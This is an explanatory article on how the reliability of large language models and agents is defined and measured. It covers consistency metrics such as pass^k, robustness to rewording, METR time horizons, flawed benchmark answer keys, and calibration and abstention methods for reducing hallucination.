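# Assessing and assuring the reliability of large language models

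## What reliability means and how it is measured

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should under stated conditions, as distinct from how well it can do at its best. A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, may be able to do a task but not do it every time. People use these models to answer questions and write software, and also as agents, which act through tools over several steps to do things like search, edit files or issue refunds. One correct refund in a demonstration shows that an agent can issue refunds, but a shop that uses it to serve ten thousand customers also needs to know how often it will get a refund wrong, and whether it will treat a customer who words the request oddly the same as everyone else.

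Researchers often use the word "reliability" without defining it. ICLR (2024), one of the main machine-learning conferences, listed "Reliability assurance and assessment of LLMs" first among the topics in its call for papers for a workshop on Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models, but gave no definition. *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, the organisers' summary by Wang, Wang and colleagues, also mentions reliability without defining it. The call listed attacks as separate topics, in line with the usual distinction between reliability, which concerns ordinary variation and accidental faults, and security, which concerns people who try to make a system fail.

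Assessment measures how reliable a system is. It might find, for example, that a refund agent handled 480 of 500 test requests correctly. Assurance gives justified grounds for relying on the system in a stated use. For the refund agent, this requires an argument that the 500 requests resemble what customers will send, that the business can tolerate errors of the observed kind in 4% of requests, and that the agent now in service is still the one that was tested. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a dependable system as one whose service "can justifiably be trusted", and treats estimating how many faults a system has as one means of justifying that trust. The justification also has to show that the specification was adequate.

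### The engineering definition and its trouble with language models

Long before language models existed, engineers defined software reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering*, takes this definition from a 1991 standard. *Software Reliability*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, explains why the environment matters. Software does not wear out. It fails when a particular input triggers a fault that was already there. Suppose a program fails on 1% of address changes and 20% of refunds. If a business's requests are 95% address changes and 5% refunds, the program fails about 2% of the time. If the two are equally common, it fails 10.5% of the time.

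The definition therefore assumes a definition of failure, an operational profile (the distribution of requests a system receives in actual use) and bounded operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that all three are still unclear for agents built on language models.

Failure can be hard to recognise. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or produce an acceptable-looking outcome that breaks an unstated rule. In their example, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but the next caller might be somebody else. Test designers have the same difficulty. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had models serve simulated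 customers of a shop and an airline, and graded each conversation by the final state of the database and whether the replies contained the required information. They concede that an agent can pass while issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. A test can also fail an agent that acted correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier checking had found errors in the other 24.

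The operational profile is open-ended. An agent with a web browser may encounter any page, tool or user instruction, and nobody has listed these or their frequencies in advance. The operating conditions also change over time, as the surrounding software, the data and users' habits change and the provider may update the model.

These difficulties are greatest for general-purpose assistants. The shop in τ-bench, by contrast, has 15 tools, a written policy and requests that each have one correct outcome. For a job that narrow, an operator could probably write down most of what the classical definition needs. Rabanser and colleagues do not want to discard the definition. They offer measures that researchers can compute now, and note that software reliability engineering began with counting defects, before its formal models matured.

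### Why one prompt can yield different answers

Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should be the same each time.

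In practice, a model's output for the same prompt often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order changes with the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, their routines split up the sums differently for large and small batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The rounding differences can be tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on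 the same data gives identical results, which contradicts the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order.

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines asked one model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote the routines to add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with them, and 42 after some optimisation.

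Answers can differ in text and still receive the same grade, and both birthplaces are correct. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated temperature-zero runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

Removing all of this variation would not make a model reliable. A deterministic model that misreads the refund policy will give the same wrong refund to every customer who sends the same request. Its output can also change whenever the input does, and an agent rarely gets exactly the same input twice. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero but let the simulated customer's messages vary, so two conversations about the same request could go differently.

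### Counting successes over repeated runs

Developers of agent tests typically report one accuracy figure from one run, which cannot show how much results vary between runs. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested OpenAI models on data-science tasks with 100 repeated runs. The responses varied substantially in data visualisation and supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples), particularly at medium and hard difficulty.

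Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k attempts. If a task has success rate p and the runs are independent, it contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. More attempts therefore never lower pass@k or raise pass^k. pass@k suits tasks where bad attempts can be discarded, such as code generation, where a programmer can run automatic tests on ten candidate programs and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent gets only one chance with each customer.

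They also give estimators for a task with c successes in n runs: C(c, k) / C(n, k) for pass^k and 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for pass@k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Each estimate is then averaged over tasks. For example, eight runs contain 28 pairs. If six of the runs succeed, 15 pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. One pair consists of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 0.96. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

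Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as getting the same result when the same task runs again under the same conditions, and they wanted a measure of it that does not simply repeat the accuracy score. Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the probability of success on a task. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. It is 1 for a task that always ends the same way and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. With few runs per task, the estimate tends to be too high. With five runs, the number in their study, it averages 0.2 for tasks whose true value is 0.

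Two imaginary models show what these measures detect. Model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while model B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The table adds a model C, which always fails.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% on every task | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.656 | 0.64 |
| B: always solves 90% of tasks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
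| C: always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose model A solves each task with probability 0.9 on every attempt, while model B always solves 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both have an accuracy of 0.90, but A solves a task four times in a row with probability 0.9^4, or 0.656, compared with 0.90 for B. Outcome consistency is 0.8^2, or 0.64, for A and 1 for B. An operator can find out which tasks B fails and send them to staff, but A may fail on any task. If someone can easily check answers and retry, however, A is better because it has a higher pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

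Outcome consistency should be reported alongside accuracy because a model that always fails, like Model C, also scores 1. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, handles this problem by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. The ratio is 0.81 for Model A, 1 for Model B, and undefined for Model C, which scores zero on both measures.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which other models have since overtaken, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and a little under 25% in all eight attempts. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had resembled A, with the same 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had resembled B.

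High consistency is not always desirable. Someone who uses a model for brainstorming wants a different list each time.

### Changing the conditions

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when the wording, data format or surrounding software changes but the task does not. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy under the changed condition divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

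In their first example, an agent books the right flight for "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning", but searches the wrong date when a colleague asks to leave "on Friday AM". In the second, a flight database changes the order of its fields and its date format, from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025, and an agent that relied on the old layout reads the wrong departure time. In the third, a search tool returns an error because its server is briefly down. A robust agent retries or looks elsewhere, while a brittle one reports that there were no results.

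Because the ratio compares two averages, it can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the ratio is 1. An earlier study by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), suggests that this happens often. They tested 13 models with deterministic decoding on factual and mathematical questions, using rewordings that had passed automatic checks for equivalence. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings.

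Rewording a prompt also changes results more than rerunning it does. In the later study, Faghih and colleagues found that answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. Asking each question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, lowered the share of questions with all five answers right by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. A pass^k figure from a single prompt is therefore probably too high for a service whose users word their requests differently.

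The same study includes a real pair of models like A and B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had average scores across five wordings within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 8B led by 10.0 points when a model had to answer correctly under all five wordings, and trailed by 9.3 points when one correct answer was enough. The two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 such nearly tied pairs. Most of these models are small or old, and the gaps may differ for current ones, but a tie on average accuracy is a poor reason to treat two models as interchangeable.

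Users cannot tell from any of these figures which answers to doubt. A model's stated confidence can help them if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Answers given at 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how to make models reliable. Some expect reliability to come with greater capability, since a model that never errs is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability alongside large gains in accuracy, and argue that developers must pursue reliability as a separate goal. Others expect models to keep making mistakes, and want them to recognise their likely errors and either decline or pass the case to a person. Still others hold that no property of the model is enough, and that guarantees must come from outside it.

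## The dispute over whether more capable models are more reliable

### The case that reliability follows capability

A model can be highly consistent without being perfect. If it attempts each task four times and 99.9% of all attempts succeed, it must solve at least 99.6% of tasks on all four attempts, because each failed attempt affects only one task. People who expect errors to keep getting rarer can therefore expect more capable models to be more reliable.

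The main evidence that errors are getting rarer comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

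Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If that is right, later agents will succeed 80% and then 99% of the time on tasks that agents now complete half the time, but it is unclear how long this will take.

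The trend is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's task suite contains few very long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around Cotra's twelve hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

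*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on work that called for judgment. Models also designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The case for steady progress is therefore strongest for work that a computer can check, which is also the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

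### How far 50% is from 99%

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for predicting an agent's reliability from its horizon. He assumed that the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is its 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of two-hour tasks and a quarter of four-hour tasks.

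Setting 2^(−t/T) equal to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of t = T × log₂(1/0.99), or about T/69. Raising the success rate on a task of length T from 50% to 99% therefore requires a 50% horizon 69 times as long, which is about 6.1 doublings. The table repeats this calculation for other success rates, using a horizon of twelve hours and a doubling time of four months.

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate | Doublings to bring a twelve-hour task to that rate | Time needed |
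|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | none |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 6.1 | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 9.4 | 38 months |

Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 3.3 more doublings, or 13 months. If the constant-hazard model is right, greater capability does bring reliability, but about two years after the first impressive demonstration, and later still for work that can tolerate only one error in a thousand.

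Success falls as tasks get longer, as the constant-hazard model predicts, but length explains only part of the failures. METR's results for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, are an example. GPT-5 attempted each task of 90 minutes to three hours six times, and it succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. A constant hazard implies success rates between 40% and 63% on tasks of this length, so at most 7% of them should have had all successes or all failures.

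Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant hazard in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 30-minute horizon would complete 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute ones. Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

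The two-year delay is therefore a rough guide at best. GPT-5 was already dependable on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying would not have helped with the third that it always failed. Two years could also underestimate the average delay. If some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length, the 99% horizon would be below T/69.

### The case that reliability is a separate goal

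Doubts that more capable models are more reliable predate agents. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily tuned models of that period often gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question, and still made mistakes on easy questions.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the two kinds of progress directly. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also gave the models five paraphrases of each instruction, changed data formats and tool interfaces, and injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%.

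Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Most handled faults and changed formats well, but many had more trouble with rewording, so an agent might recover from a failed database call and then mishandle a request phrased in unfamiliar words.

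Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will have it anyway. They accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, but call the point "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. They add that equally accurate models can still differ in reliability, as models A and B do. Their argument about harder tests is weak, because a new benchmark doesn't make a business's own task harder. A model that handles a shop's refund requests could reach near-perfect accuracy on them while the best models still score 60% on the newest benchmarks.

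The small overall gain probably also understates progress. Two of the three robustness scores were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to improve. The consistency score depends partly on the order of actions and the cost of each run, which matter to an auditor or a budget holder but not to a customer who wants the right refund. The researchers also set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer that setting and ran at the provider's defaults. Any random sampling in those defaults would lower their scores. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than their non-reasoning counterparts, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

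The study also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But constant failure, as in model C, also counts as consistency. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A small model that improves from 10% to 50% therefore becomes less consistent. Some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, as one would expect if they failed the hardest ones every time. Failure cannot explain differences in the consistency of costs, because the researchers calculated that measure from successful runs only. A fair comparison of outcome consistency would use tasks on which small and large models have similar success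 rates.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the public dashboard for this work, repeats the paper's conclusions. The newest models in the paper include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released more capable ones.

### Failures on easy questions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including some of those newer ones, on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

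The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which counts a family of prompts as passed only if the model succeeds on every variant in every repeated run. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%. The measure appears to require sixteen correct answers per family, four for each of its four prompts. If it required only one correct answer per prompt, a model that is right 96% of the time would pass at least 84% of families, or 82% if the 96% is rounded up from 95.5%, so a score of 80.5% would not be possible.

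If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right in only 61% of families (0.97^16 = 0.61), and models with 96% and 98% accuracy would do so in 52% and 72%. The five models did much better, so their errors must cluster in a minority of families. With 3% of all attempts wrong and 14% of families affected, a model fails about one attempt in five within the affected families and none elsewhere. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. An operator who knew this could make the system considerably more reliable by not using the model for visual tasks.

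Both sides can use these results. Twelve representative models scored between 98.5% and 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of family pass^4, but between 18.6% and 92.4% on family pass^4 itself. A buyer who looked only at the models' best performance would have missed this difference. Yet the model with the highest family pass^4 score is also among the most capable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places it among the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The contrast between the two measures may show only that family pass@4 is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones.

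None of these scores is an error rate for ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if a failure would look absurd to the public and at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The test therefore excludes questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which are presumably the great majority of easy questions. Because the filter selected questions that models available in May and June 2026 got wrong, later models may look more improved than they are.

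### Wrong answer keys

A test cannot show that a model is more reliable than the test's answer key. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, the same as a model that fails 2% of the tasks on a test with a correct key. METR gives this problem as one reason for not reporting a 99% time horizon, since a few broken tasks could distort it. Measuring that horizon would also require many more tasks, and very short ones.

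The 24 faulty airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues identified in τ-bench are an extreme case, since a flawless agent could have failed nearly half of the airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all models, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. This is not very surprising, because an agent that fails a task every time due to a wrong answer key is measured as perfectly consistent.

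Errors in the answer keys do not explain all the remaining failures. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed faulty questions in 15 popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. Researchers need clean answer keys to distinguish such failures from errors in the benchmark.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and allow automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are harder to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graded holistically rather than automatically.

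AI companies have begun to measure the same thing in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its agents were handling more complex research tasks, succeeding more often, and could carry out some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), looked at where performance remains uneven. According to Udinmwen's account of the sequel, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

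Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons implied by benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios put the internal horizons at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the benchmark horizons are estimates converted from the Epoch index, not METR measurements, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to close the gap.

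OpenAI's numbers also fit the constant-hazard model badly. Under that model, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 37 minutes and a success rate between 1% and 11% on tasks of two to four hours, but the reported rate is 46%. Agents evidently complete many long tasks while failing a good share of short ones, and the kind of work predicts failure better than its length does. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and such tasks would keep the 80% horizon low however good the agents became.

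Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. The record covers only four months at one company, but it is the most direct evidence against the view that reliability in real work will keep pace with benchmarks, because it tracks growth rather than the level at one moment.

### What would settle the dispute

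Under the constant-hazard model, the failure rate on a task much shorter than the horizon is roughly proportional to the task's length divided by the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon should halve the failures. Researchers could test this on a fixed set of short, ordinary jobs, such as refunds and booking changes, chosen without regard to earlier failures. They would check every answer key, write each request in several ways, and run each new leading model many times under the same settings. If failures halved about every four months, waiting for better models would be a reasonable plan for this kind of work. If failures levelled off while horizons kept doubling, the case for treating reliability as a separate goal would be very strong.

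The test would have to be large, because ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent trials with no failures, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The cause of such a trend would still be unclear, because developers may already train for reliability without saying so. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the improved measures, but they cannot confirm it because companies keep their training methods private. A developer could test the effect of such training by training two copies of one model, rewarding one for average success and the other for succeeding on every repeated attempt and every wording of a task. If the second copy had the same accuracy on single attempts but a much higher pass^k, developers could improve reliability without waiting for more capable models.

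## The case for models that know when they may be wrong

A model that makes mistakes can still be dependable in use if it signals which answers are likely to be wrong, because people can then check those answers or handle the cases themselves. Suppose a refund agent would get 400 of 10,000 requests wrong. If it passes 1,000 requests to staff, including 360 of those 400, it makes 40 errors on the remaining 9,000. Its error rate falls from 4% to about 0.4%, even though it is no better at handling refunds. Passing on 1,000 requests at random would have caught only about 40 errors and left the rate at about 4%.

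This view doesn't depend on eliminating errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that a model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer.

### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. To calculate it, evaluators group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

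Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. Papers usually report it as AUROC.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

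The table compares three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |

The first model, which gives every answer 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell from its confidence which 30 answers are wrong. A reviewer who checks the second model's 40 answers given at 40% confidence finds 24 of the 30 errors. The third model has the worst calibration and Brier score, but a reviewer who checks all its answers below 98.5% confidence finds all 30 errors and checks no correct answers. An operator can repair bad calibration afterwards by looking up how often answers at each confidence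 level were right, but this can't make the first model's confidence useful because it is the same for every answer.

### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to each token of its answer. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they mean the same thing, so token probabilities can be low when only the phrasing is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues, who note that users of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, instead asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task.

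A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples ten answers to a question, and a language model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The method then computes the entropy of the clusters, −Σ p ln p, where p is a cluster's share of the probability, or its share of the ten answers if the token probabilities are hidden.

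In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). If seven of ten answers were KRAS G12C and three were KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A system can decline to answer when the entropy is above a threshold.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a discrimination of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The clustering step can make errors, such as treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began. The models were also small or old by current standards.

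A more serious weakness is that an error the model repeats every time has an entropy of 0, the same as a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors, and *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calls them the "wrong-consensus trap". They are common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy computed from five samples had a discrimination of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA.

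Two improvements address this. One is to use probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* also tested these, and they reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same questions. Probes need access to the model's internal activity and checked answers to learn from. The other improvement is to compare different models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when a model confidently repeats an answer, other models disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong. In tests with five small models on ten tasks, adding this disagreement to the usual score improved decisions about when to abstain. *CoE* (2026) builds on the same idea. Comparing models presumably works less well for popular misconceptions, since models that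 learned from much the same text may all have picked them up.

### Why models guess

Models often answer even when signs of doubt can be detected. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper OpenAI summarized, attributes this to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

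Later training removes many of these errors, but developers judge the trained models with tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and it has no chance if it declines to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

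"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes setting a confidence threshold t, giving one point for a right answer and none for declining, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but the paper newly proposes telling the model the threshold, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in specialist tests that few developers look at.

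The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models either answered normally or used a safeguard in which it produced two answers, judged whether they were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, normal | Score with a stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
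|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if judging by accuracy alone, but would adopt it for all four if using the stated penalty. Stating the penalty also changed how the models answered. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. However, the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

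Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. It is also unclear how much of today's guessing the tests cause. Developers evidently consider more than leaderboard scores, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, even though the older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. On the same factual questions, o4-mini gets more than three quarters wrong.

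To my mind the bigger difficulty is that a penalty cannot supply discrimination that a model lacks.

A hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence in every answer, and is right on 70 of 100 questions, would answer every question at a confidence threshold of 50% and decline every question at 75%, including the 70 it would get right.

### Training with penalties

Several groups have since built such penalties into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches a model only one threshold. TruthRL, an earlier method, used a penalty of 1 and so taught a threshold of 50%. Reinforced Hesitation, also earlier, needed a separate model for each penalty. The paper's method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. In tests on several benchmarks and model sizes, this training largely preserved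 the model's general abilities.

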